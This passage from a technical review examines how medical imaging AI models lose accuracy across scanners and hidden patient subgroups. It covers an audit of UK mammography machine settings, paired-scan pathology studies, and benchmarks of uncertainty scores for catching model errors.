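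The other two products read chest X-rays, and their results differ less between scanner makers. One detected 80.6% of nodules on Konica images, 77.8% on Fujifilm and 75.9% on Philips. The test had only 76 nodules, or about 25 per maker, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

The Japanese figures probably understate how often anyone tests across scanners. Walston and colleagues remark that many published studies already compare results by scanner manufacturer, though they did not count these studies. The manufacturer's name also only partly describes the acquisition settings. Kikuchi and colleagues recorded manufacturers and hospitals, but not scanner models, software versions or protocols.

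### Mammography machines in British clinics

Mackenzie and colleagues studied how much those finer details vary among machines in use. British medical physicists check each mammography machine by regularly imaging the TORMAM phantom, a plastic test object with breast-like structures. The headers of these images contain the machine's settings but no patient data. They asked 35 physics departments for the headers, and 28 sent them. The researchers mostly did not ask for the images, because the phantoms vary in construction and pictures of two different phantoms are hard to compare.

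The audit covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK breast screening programme. It uses the latest suitable image from each machine between January 2023 and February 2024.

| Machine | Number in audit | Workstation software versions | Image processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
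| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The software column adds up to 36 combinations of machine and software version. Testing each one on 138 cancers would take nearly 5,000 cancers in total, or about 710,000 screening examinations at 7 cancers per 1,000. Separating the machines further by processing, dose or grid would require more.

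Those settings also vary. Most of the GE Pristina machines used one of two contrast settings, with 74 machines on one and 40 on the other. Clinics were using all three of GE's sharpening levels. The seven Fujifilm machines belonged to five screening units, and each unit had its own processing settings.

A higher dose reduces image noise, but the exposure takes longer and the patient has more time to move, which can blur the image. Of the 135 GE machines, 116 used the standard dose and 19 used a higher one. Doses varied much more among the 75 Siemens machines. Only 25 used the standard dose, 5 used less, and 45 used more, including 8 at 150% of the standard. Machines of the same make can also differ physically. All the Hologic 3Dimensions machines had a grid with a linear pattern, while 78% of the older Selenia Dimensions machines had a cellular one, and this difference may change the noise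 or contrast.

For one physics department, Mackenzie and colleagues also followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024. The machines ran between two and six software versions at any one time. One version was in use for ten years and was still running at the end, while others were used for only a year or two. A developer who spends several years collecting cancer cases and their follow-up could therefore end up with a test set in which some images come from software that clinics no longer use.

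Version numbers are an imperfect guide to what changed, because some updates don't affect the images and manufacturers' release notes are not always complete. Mackenzie and colleagues identify version 1.10.0.412 as the Hologic upgrade that raised Mia's recall rate in Scotland, whereas the Scottish study gave the new version as 1.8. The release notes for 1.10.0.412 list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick and an optional change to how the breast edge looks, and either could plausibly affect a model. Machines with closely related software could also have different processing settings, with up to five combinations in one group of versions.

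A hospital would have trouble comparing its own settings with those in a validation study. The processing field is often a string of letters and numbers with no key, and some headers are incomplete or wrong. Headers from phantom images can also differ from those from patient images. For example, none of the Hologic phantom images used the curved compression paddles that clinics probably use on patients.

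The audit shows that British machines differ in ways that could affect a model. It contains no measurements of AI performance, so a screening unit cannot use it to determine which differences are harmless. Mackenzie and colleagues plan to test whether the differences change the scores that AI products give.

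## Studies of how accuracy changes across scanners and patient groups

The most direct way to learn whether a scanner affects a model is to image the same thing on several scanners and compare the model's outputs. The patient and the disease are identical, so a consistent difference almost certainly comes from the scanner. Pathologists can do this easily because a glass slide can be scanned many times without harming anyone.

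### The same slides on different scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast tumour slides, one per patient, on five devices from three manufacturers. The slides came from one Stockholm hospital. Two of the devices were the same Hamamatsu model, which gave the researchers a control for differences between individual machines.

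Thiringer and colleagues used the resulting 1,920 images to test 13 pathology foundation models and one older network trained on everyday photographs. A pathology foundation model is a large network that turns an image of tissue into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its developers train it on a very large number of images, usually without diagnoses. Other teams leave it unchanged, or "frozen", and train a small classifier on its embeddings. Thiringer's team trained its classifiers on slides from a public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, to predict tumour grade and three molecular markers. It then ran the classifiers on the Stockholm slides.

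The scanner made little difference to AUC, although most models graded tumours slightly worse on scans from a lower-magnification Grundium device. The models' answers for individual slides were much less stable. Agreement between the five scans of each slide, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the model and the task. Kappa is 1 if all five scans of every slide get the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

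The predicted probabilities also shifted between most pairs of scanners. AUC doesn't measure this. Suppose three slides score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70 on one scanner, and each scores 0.10 more on another. The order is the same, so the AUC is too, but with a threshold of 0.5 the second slide changes from negative to positive. The two sets of probabilities can't both be well calibrated, since the slides and their true answers are the same. A rule that defers any slide whose top class score is below 0.6 would defer one of the three slides on the first scanner and two on the second.

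Thiringer and colleagues took the embedding of each slide on one scanner and looked for the most similar embedding among all the slides on another. Between the low-magnification Grundium scanner and the Philips one, the best model found the same slide 81.8% of the time and the worst 25.8%. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, every model was almost perfect, so the differences between scanners aren't just variation from one scan to the next.

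Newer and larger models were not reliably more consistent across scanners. The two most consistent models had learned from images paired with captions, but they were not the most accurate at the prediction tasks. A model can look consistent because it barely distinguishes one tumour from another. The network trained on everyday photographs produced very similar embeddings for the same slide on different scanners, but it also produced similar embeddings for different patients, and its AUC was low.

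The experiment's main weakness is that it covers only one hospital, one type of tissue and four scanner models. By the exact version of the rule of three, a foundation model that passed on all four could fail on up to 53% of scanner models. Other paired studies are not much broader. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that the scanner affected all five foundation models in a study of 323 lung cancer specimens and six machines. *SCORPION* (2025) has 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, but Thiringer and colleagues point out that the samples come from only 48 slides.

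Developers can also train models on paired scans. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that uses samples of 46 tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The model receives a small patch of tissue under one combination of stain and scanner, and has to find the matching patch among 900 under another combination. The candidates all share the same stain and scanner, so the model has to use the tissue itself to find the match.

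SPECTRA made all seven foundation models in the study more consistent. In tests that included scanners withheld from training, the models correctly matched between 75% and 98% of patches across scanners before SPECTRA was applied, and over 99% after. The tests used the same pieces of tissue as training, so they were easier than tests on slides from a new hospital would be. Calibration got worse for several of the models on a separate set of benchmarks, so better embeddings don't guarantee trustworthy probabilities, which many uncertainty scores use.

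### Travelling volunteers and scanned fruit

In MRI, volunteers can travel between sites so that the same people are scanned on different machines. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of ways to make scans from different machines comparable, recommends data from these volunteers because they avoid the bias that arises when hospitals serve different populations. The studies cover many machines but very few people. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026) uses data from 126 sessions with 15 volunteers at nine sites, and from one healthy man scanned on 116 machines.

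*CATNUS* (2025) presents a model that outlines small structures deep in the brain. Its developers ran it on 80 scans of that same man from 20 scanners and measured how much the volumes varied. Nobody had outlined the structures on those scans by hand, so the test could only measure consistency, and a model that gave the same wrong volume every time would have scored perfectly. Scanning healthy volunteers also can't show whether a model misses more tumours on some scanners. The design is hardly possible for CT and mammography, because each extra scan exposes the volunteer to more radiation.

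Scanning objects instead of patients avoids these problems, but objects are much simpler. Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, scanned four kiwis, four limes, four apples and four onions with five MRI sequences. A sequence is the pattern of radio pulses that determines which tissues look bright. From each scan they computed 107 radiomics features, which are numbers describing the shape, brightness and texture of an outlined region. They then trained a classifier to tell the four types of produce apart.

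Their main result is a loss of up to 40% when the sequence changes, but the detailed results include larger losses. A classifier trained on one sequence with all 107 features had an F1 score of 0.29 when the researchers tested it across sequences. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Guessing among four equally common kinds of fruit would score about 0.25. A classifier restricted to eight features that were stable across all five sequences scored 0.86 in the same comparison. Its calibration error was also lower, at less than 0.15, compared with 0.25 to 0.30 for the classifier that used all 107 features.

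The study changed the MRI sequence, and two sequences may show the same tissue with opposite contrast by design. The training and test data also contained the same 16 objects. These figures therefore don't estimate how accuracy would change if a hospital bought a new scanner. The study is still useful because it shows that the loss of accuracy depended heavily on which features the classifier used. Developers can reduce the loss if they know beforehand which features stay stable.

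### Comparing whole datasets

Most studies have no paired scans, so researchers train on one collection of images and test on another. Sharma and Tapadiva did this with photographs of white blood cells in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026). For each of 15 frozen models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's embeddings of 10,298 images from one make of microscope system. They then tested the classifiers on three other public datasets, one of which includes pictures taken with a smartphone through a microscope.

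On held-out images from the original dataset, all 15 models had nearly perfect F1 scores, between 0.98 and 0.997 averaged over five cell types. On the other datasets, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.70. (The abstract gives the fall as 34% to 72%, but the individual results show falls of 29% to 75%.) The models' ranking on the original dataset also did not reliably hold on the others. DinoBloom-L, which was made for blood cells, ranked first on the original dataset but tenth on the dataset that differed most from it. On that dataset, a smaller version of DinoBloom recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and mislabelled 57% as neutrophils, a different type of white cell.

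Sharma and Tapadiva measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Averaged over all models and targets, the error was 0.004 on the original dataset and 0.35 on the others. On those other datasets, confidence and accuracy differed by about 35 percentage points on average, and the classifiers were generally too confident.

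They tried to correct this with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant chosen on the original dataset barely helped, leaving the calibration error at 0.32. Choosing the constant with the new dataset's true labels reduced the error to 0.07, but an uncertainty score is supposed to reduce the need for labelled cases from a new site. Poor calibration doesn't by itself rule out useful deferral, though.

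A simple classifier could identify which of the four datasets a cell came from using only the embeddings, with at least 99% accuracy, even after the researchers balanced the cell types. Software that monitors embeddings might therefore detect a new source of images, as Roschewitz and colleagues found with mammography scanners. DinoBloom failed on real images from another laboratory, but simulated stain changes barely affected it, so a stress test with artificial colours would have been falsely reassuring.

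Sharma and Tapadiva can't tell how much of the loss comes from the microscope, because the laboratory, stain, blood preparation and patients changed along with it. The datasets also lacked consistent patient identifiers, so cells from one patient could be in both the training and test parts of the original dataset, which would inflate the results on that dataset. DinoBloom's developers had used all three target datasets in its initial training, so the datasets were not new to that model.

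### Does MRI suffer more than CT?

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared several types of imaging in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, which predates most of the work on foundation models. They split each of seven public datasets in two by scanner manufacturer, trained a separate network on each half, and tested both networks on both halves. AUC was lower on the other manufacturer's images for 11 of the 14 networks.

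| Type of image | Datasets | Settings | Average change in AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 2 | 4 | −0.097 | −0.286 to +0.005 |
| X-ray | 1 | 2 | −0.067 | −0.116 to −0.018 |
| CT | 4 | 8 | −0.020 | −0.056 to +0.013 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how much each technique depends on settings that vary between scanners. CT has a physical scale. The scanner estimates how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, μ, and converts it to Hounsfield units:

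1000 × (μ − μ of water) / μ of water.

Any properly calibrated CT scanner gives water a value of 0 and air about −1000 Hounsfield units. Slice thickness and the reconstruction filter still affect sharpness and noise, but a tissue's brightness is largely comparable across scanners.

MRI has no such scale. In a basic type of sequence, the signal from a tissue is proportional to

(1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2).

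T1 and T2 are properties of the tissue, while the hospital's protocol sets the times TR and TE. If two tissues differ only in T2, one at 80 milliseconds and the other at 100, the second is 22% brighter than the first with a TE of 80 milliseconds and 35% brighter with a TE of 120. Guo and colleagues rescaled every image to the same average and spread of brightness before training, but that can't undo a change in the contrast between particular tissues.

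An ordinary X-ray falls somewhere in between. Its brightness depends on everything the beam passes through, the beam's energy, and the manufacturer's image processing, and it has no standard unit.

The explanation is plausible, but the results support it only weakly. The large MRI loss comes mostly from one prostate dataset. A network trained on Siemens scans had an AUC of 0.79 on other Siemens scans and 0.51, close to chance, on scans from other makers. But the scans from other makers seem to have been harder, since a network trained on them reached only 0.69. Comparing the two networks on those same scans gives a loss of 0.19 instead of 0.29. Without the prostate data, the average MRI loss is 0.03, about half the X-ray loss and close to the CT loss. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset.

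Splitting scans by manufacturer also splits them by patient and sometimes by hospital. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, and if those centres mostly used scanners from different manufacturers, the comparison partly measures differences in their patients and in how they labelled tumours.

### What paired and unpaired studies can tell a hospital

A hospital needs paired scans, with the same slides scanned on the old and new machines, to tell whether a new scanner changed a model's output. If the slides score higher on the new machine, the hospital can adjust the threshold for that machine with some confidence. An unpaired comparison can't justify that adjustment, because a change in the patients might have caused the difference.

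A hospital considering a model developed elsewhere will differ from the developer's hospital in its machines, patients and laboratory methods all at once, and a paired study leaves out most of those differences. Thiringer and colleagues, for example, used slides prepared by one laboratory and compared the five scanners with one another, not with the scanners that produced the training images. A comparison between whole datasets is closer to what the hospital will experience, although it can't show which difference caused a problem.

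The size of the loss therefore varies with the study design. AUC barely changed between scanners for the Stockholm slides, but F1 fell sharply between the blood-cell datasets. The tissues, tasks and accuracy measures differ too much to subtract one result from the other, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole blood-cell loss to scanners.

### Hidden subgroups

Accuracy can also vary within a single hospital's images, between subgroups that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

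A well-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays detected the condition with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat pneumothorax. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

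The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease, which worked for most of the test set because 80% of the cases had one. But patients with a drain are already being treated. The overall AUC was therefore most misleading about untreated patients, who most need a warning because their condition can be fatal.

In a second example, a model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the lower rate hardly affected the overall figure and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

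Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the subtypes in advance and label them, which takes a lot of work and misses any subtypes they don't think of. Someone can inspect the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook rare ones. An algorithm can also group similar images into clusters, and a person then checks the clusters with high error rates.

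They tried the third approach with k-means, a standard method that assigns each image to the nearest of a few cluster centres. It worked well for pneumothorax, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. It failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained nearly the same proportions of each. Faulty labels probably explain part of the AUC gap, because the dataset marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

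### How clustering found 15 subgroups

Bissoto and colleagues used a more elaborate, five-step clustering method to sort the chest X-rays for their enlarged-heart model into 15 groups.

1. CLIP, a network trained on everyday images and their captions, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, which a standard technique then shortens. These features capture things like the angle of the view and visible tubes, whether or not they matter for the diagnosis.
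2. The heart model's own prediction is added to the description of each image.
3. An algorithm fits 15 groups to 22,263 images that the heart model did not train on. Each group has a size, a typical range of image features and a typical prediction.
4. Each of the 22,281 test images goes to the group that fits it best.
5. The researchers use the true diagnoses to measure accuracy in each group, and compare the group with all the other images.

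In the third step, the algorithm looks for the groups that give the highest value of

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(featuresᵢ | group j) × P(predictionᵢ | group j)^γ.

The outer sum runs over images and the inner one over groups. An image adds more to the total if some group closely matches both its features and its prediction. The exponent γ controls how much the prediction counts. The true diagnosis doesn't appear in the formula, so hospitals can sort new patients' images into the groups before diagnosis.

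Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded features such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. (The abstract gives 0.90 as the top of the first range.)

### How much of the gap is real

Much of the difference in accuracy could arise even if the model worked equally well in every group. Accuracy depends on how common the disease is:

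accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

The model's overall sensitivity is 47% and its specificity 94%, so it is right far more often about healthy hearts than enlarged ones. Across the discovered groups, the share of images with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61%. With the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere, accuracy would be 90% in the group with the smallest share and 65% in the group with the largest, which covers most of the accuracy range that Bissoto and colleagues found. Across the recorded groups, the share ranged only from 10% to 24%, which would give accuracies of 89% and 83%.

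The researchers therefore also report sensitivity, specificity and AUC. These varied between groups too, though partly because the clustering used the model's own predictions.

The group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, has 98% sensitivity and 2% specificity, which means the model called almost all of its images positive. Its accuracy is therefore close to the share of those positive predictions that are correct. The published overall figures imply that about 58% of all the model's positive predictions are correct, so they are no less reliable in this group than usual. The group's AUC, 0.67, is low partly because its images all have high scores, which leaves little room to rank them. It was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

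One of the more informative groups contained many images with pacemakers, a feature missing from the dataset's own records. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on 200 images with known pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With only 200 images, the gain could be due to chance, but the example shows how a cluster can reveal a feature worth checking.

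The researchers also tested the method on X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. The clustering correctly separated all four combinations of marks. But the marks were deliberately strong, and real differences between patients may be much fainter. The groups also depend on the network used to analyze the images. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a network trained on biomedical images, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease, up from none.

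Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, object that doctors often can't tell what the images in a discovered group have in common. Their alternative, CAPRA, uses the image to predict named features, such as the patient's age band, the view or the image quality. It calibrates those predictions on a small set of images with full records. A doctor can understand a group labelled "poor image quality". But CAPRA can only find groups defined by features somebody chose to name, so it would have missed the chest drains unless someone had already suspected them.

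### Using subgroups to decide what to defer

The clustering doesn't need a diagnosis, so a hospital could use it as a crude uncertainty score. Each new image would get the error rate the researchers measured for its group, and images from the worst groups would go to a radiologist. Bissoto and colleagues recommend this for a group associated with heavier men, in which sensitivity was only 10% (± 10 percentage points).

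A radiologist who reread this group's unflagged images would find slightly fewer missed cases per image than by rereading unflagged images at random. Although the model's sensitivity is low in this group, enlarged hearts are also rare in it. If 8% of the group's images show one, as the model's accuracy there suggests, then 80 in every 1,000 do, and the model misses about 72 of them. That is 7.6% of the 946 images it leaves unflagged, compared with about 9% in the test set as a whole.

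Differences in prevalence make it harder to compare how well a model works in different groups, but any decision about which images a person should read has to take them into account. The groups to defer to a person are therefore those with the most errors per image. The model was wrong on 39% of images in the group of positive predictions, 24% in the pacemaker group and 23% in a group of mostly women with tubes or other devices, compared with 13% overall.

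This scheme could fail on a new scanner, because the algorithm has to place every image in one of its 15 groups, even if the image is unlike any earlier one. The scheme would then give the image an error rate measured on other scanners.

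## Uncertainty scores and the errors they catch in benchmarks

The clustering scheme gives every image in a group the same error rate, but most uncertainty methods score each image separately, using the model's output, the disagreement between several outputs, or the image's distance from the training images. Researchers have compared these scores on datasets with known answers to check which errors each score would have caught.

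### Scores from a single output

A classification network produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into class scores that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, the "top class score" of the earlier sections. The lower it is, the more uncertain the case. Predictive entropy uses all the classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

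Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Two cases with the same top class score can have different entropies. Class scores of 0.66, 0.34 and 0 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, while scores of 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17 have 1.26 bits. With only two classes, entropy falls as the top class score rises from 0.5 to 1, so the two measures rank cases by uncertainty in the same order.

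Neither measure suits a model with a decision threshold far from 0.5. At Mia's original threshold of 0.1117, a mammogram that scores 0.12 for cancer is barely positive, yet its top class score is 0.88, for "no cancer". The decision margin avoids this problem by measuring how far the raw score is from its value at the threshold.

### Noise, lack of knowledge and disagreement

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a tumour edge that experts draw differently. More training cases don't reduce it, though a better scanner might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data can reduce it. Lambert and colleagues classify scores from a single softmax output as purely aleatoric, because these scores don't account for uncertainty in the network's weights.

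Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes several models that all fit the training data. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately from different random starting weights. It multiplies the computation needed for training and for every prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes this extra computation as often prohibitive, and treats it as an open question whether one network's confidence can come close to an ensemble's in medical imaging.

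Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. The network then behaves like a collection of slightly different networks.

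With M sets of class scores from either method, the disagreement between them is

I = H(average of the pₘ) − average of the H(pₘ).

This quantity is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. The entropy of the average measures total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual outputs measures the aleatoric part. What remains is the epistemic part. Suppose three models each give a probability of cancer:

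| Three outputs | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 | less than 0.01 |

The model outputs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 have the same average, so they have the same predictive entropy. But in the first set every model scores the image as ambiguous, while the second set varies because the models have learned different things about images of this kind.

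Now suppose that the outputs 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 are for a healthy woman's mammogram from a new scanner, whose processing makes normal dense tissue look like a tumour. All three models learned the same cue from the old scanner's images, so all three are wrong for the same reason. Total uncertainty and disagreement are both close to zero, so neither flags the error.

How often this happens depends on how much the models have in common. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, took 11 publicly available pretrained networks and trained a small outlining layer on top of each for five segmentation tasks. They counted roughly the lowest third of Dice scores as failures. If the failures of M models have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of models is

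M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

A group of four models has an effective size of four if they fail independently and one if they always fail together. Groups of four different networks averaged between 1.56 and 2.92, depending on the task.

Choi and colleagues also trained several outlining layers on the same pretrained network, a way to build an ensemble from a foundation model with little computation. The Dice scores of such closely related models had average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 across the tasks, compared with 0.23 to 0.68 for the other pairs. When two models fail on the same scan, they can draw different wrong outlines, and comparing the outlines would reveal the problem. But layers on the same network also tended to make their mistakes in the same places, and comparing their outlines can't detect those shared mistakes.

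### Changing the image

Test-time augmentation alters an image in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as rotating or rescaling it, and measures how much the same model's output varies.

Tran, Desser and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Transformer-Convolutional Neural Network for Segmentation of Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, used this method with a model that outlines brain haemorrhages, and the swelling around them, on CT. If V₀ is the volume of the original outline and Vᵢ the volume on the i-th altered copy, their score is the average of

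|Vᵢ − V₀| / (Vᵢ + V₀).

If the original volume is 20 ml and the altered volumes are 18, 25 and 20 ml, the score is 0.055. An outline that moved to the wrong place without changing size would score zero.

The score flagged 7 of 396 scans from Yale (1.8%) and 24 of 943 from hospitals in Berlin and Hamburg (2.5%). The flagged scans had lower Dice coefficients and were more likely to show haemorrhages in the lower part of the brain. The trial that supplied the training scans had excluded these haemorrhages, so the score seems to have detected a real gap in the training data. However, the median Dice for haemorrhages fell from 0.93 at Yale to 0.86 at the German hospitals. Because so few German scans were flagged, most of that loss must have occurred in unflagged scans, which nobody would have reviewed.

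### Distance from the training data

Another kind of score ignores the model's answer and measures how unusual the image is. It uses the features in the image's embedding. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here f is the list of features for the new image, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, d is also large when features combine in unusual ways. If brightness and contrast rise together in the training images, a bright image with low contrast has a large d even if each value is ordinary on its own. Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training images, or estimate how densely training images fill the feature space around the new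 one.

Researchers call an image unlike the training data "out of distribution", and they call these methods out-of-distribution detectors. A detector could catch the three models' confident error in the mammogram example if the new scanner's images have different features from the training images. It might also flag all the other images from that scanner, including those the models read correctly.

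### How benchmarks measure the errors caught

Benchmarks usually rank test cases by confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident ones. Plotting that error rate against the share answered gives the risk-coverage curve. ("Coverage" in this name means the share answered, and has nothing to do with the coverage of conformal prediction, which outputs sets of possible labels.)

The area under the curve, AURC, is the error rate averaged over every share of cases the model could answer, taking the most confident first. Suppose a model gets one of four cases wrong. If the wrong case has the lowest confidence, the error rates for answering one, two, three and four cases are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which average about 6%. If it has the highest confidence, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average about 52%. A confidence score unrelated to correctness gives 25% on average, the model's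 overall error rate.

AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the score ranks errors. Failure AUC measures only the ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model with many errors can have a good failure AUC and still leave many errors among the cases it answers.

For segmentation, researchers measure the degree of error, usually as 1 minus the Dice coefficient, instead of marking each result right or wrong. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, explain why ranking alone is a poor measure. Suppose four scans have errors of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. A rank correlation falls by the same amount whether a score swaps the best two scans or the worst two. But swapping the best two means trusting a poor outline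 over a good one and raises AURC by 0.10, while swapping the worst two raises it by only 0.002.

### Nine scores on four classification tasks

Bungert and colleagues tested nine scores in their 2023 benchmark, including the top class score, predictive entropy, three versions of Monte Carlo dropout, and several methods that train a network to predict its own reliability. The table gives AURC in percent for the top class score, with the best result among the nine in brackets.

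| Task | No shift | Other hospital or laboratory batch | New disease variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 (14.4) | 23.1 (22.1) | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.54 (0.54) | 0.80 (0.79) | 49.3 (45.5) |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 (7.5) | 32.4 (31.8) | – |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 (4.0) | – | 12.1 (11.5) |

No score reliably prevented silent failures. On skin lesions, AURC rose from 0.54 on familiar subtypes to 49.3 on the two new ones. AURC alone doesn't show how much of that rise came from the classifier's mistakes. But unless the score ranked errors worse than chance, the classifier must have got about half of the images or more wrong. Its error rate would be about 49% if the score was no better than chance and about 81% if the score ranked the errors perfectly.

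The more elaborate scores rarely improved much on the top class score once conditions changed. Averaging the top class score over Monte Carlo dropout runs did best overall, but only by a small margin. The benchmark did not include deep ensembles.

The best-performing score also changed from one shift to the next. One score, in which the network learns to estimate its own confidence, did best on the new skin subtypes and worst on the new kinds of lung nodule. It beat all the others on unfamiliar skin images from one clinic but did poorly on those from another. Dropout made the scores worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. A hospital can't pick the right score for its next scanner from results like these, because the choice depends on how that scanner's images will differ.

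### Ensembles that compare outlines

Zenk and colleagues got a more encouraging result for segmentation. They tested scores on six datasets covering brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and the lungs of Covid patients. The tests included new hospitals, MRI scanners from makers not in the training data, and a higher share of low-grade brain tumours.

A segmentation model gives an uncertainty for every voxel, and a score has to combine these into one number per scan. Averaging them can make a large organ look doubtful merely because it has a long edge, where voxels are nearly always uncertain. The best method in the benchmark uses the finished outlines from five separately trained networks instead of the voxel uncertainties. It calculates the Dice coefficient for each of the ten possible pairs of outlines and averages the results. If the outlines are similar, confidence is high.

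This pairwise Dice score ranked first overall and was usually close to the best possible ranking. The same score computed from dropout runs of one network came a close second. On the kidney and Covid datasets, the ensemble's AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network with averaged entropy, which is like raising the average Dice of the accepted scans by 0.1. Part of that gain came from ensembles drawing better outlines. The ranking of methods barely changed when the researchers judged outlines by the distance between their edges instead of by Dice, so the pairwise score did not rank first only because outline quality was also measured with Dice.

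Some prostate scans came from patients with an endorectal coil, an MRI receiver placed in the rectum. No training scan showed this coil. The networks failed badly on these scans, but in different ways, so their disagreement revealed the failure. On a kidney scan, however, all the networks wrongly outlined the same masses outside the kidneys, so there was no disagreement to reveal the error. The kidney dataset involved no change of hospital or scanner.

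*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) points out that a method can do well on data pooled from several hospitals just by ranking scans from easy sites above those from hard ones. Suppose outlines average a Dice of 0.9 at the old hospital and 0.6 at a new one. A score that only reflects which hospital a scan came from would have a good AURC on the two together, but staff at the new hospital couldn't use it to find their worst outlines. The test sets of Zenk and colleagues mix familiar and new sites, so this may have improved some of their results.

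*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* proposes two scores that need only the image and the finished outline, so a hospital could use them without access to the vendor's network. One compares the outline's shape with reference shapes, and the other uses features from a separate foundation model. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) describes a score for brain tumours that requires access to the network. The method replaces the average and spread of the network's internal features with values from training scans, and measures how much the outline changes.

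### How many errors remain in newer tests

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reports the results separately for each site. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each possible finding on each X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were wrong, depending on the network and site.

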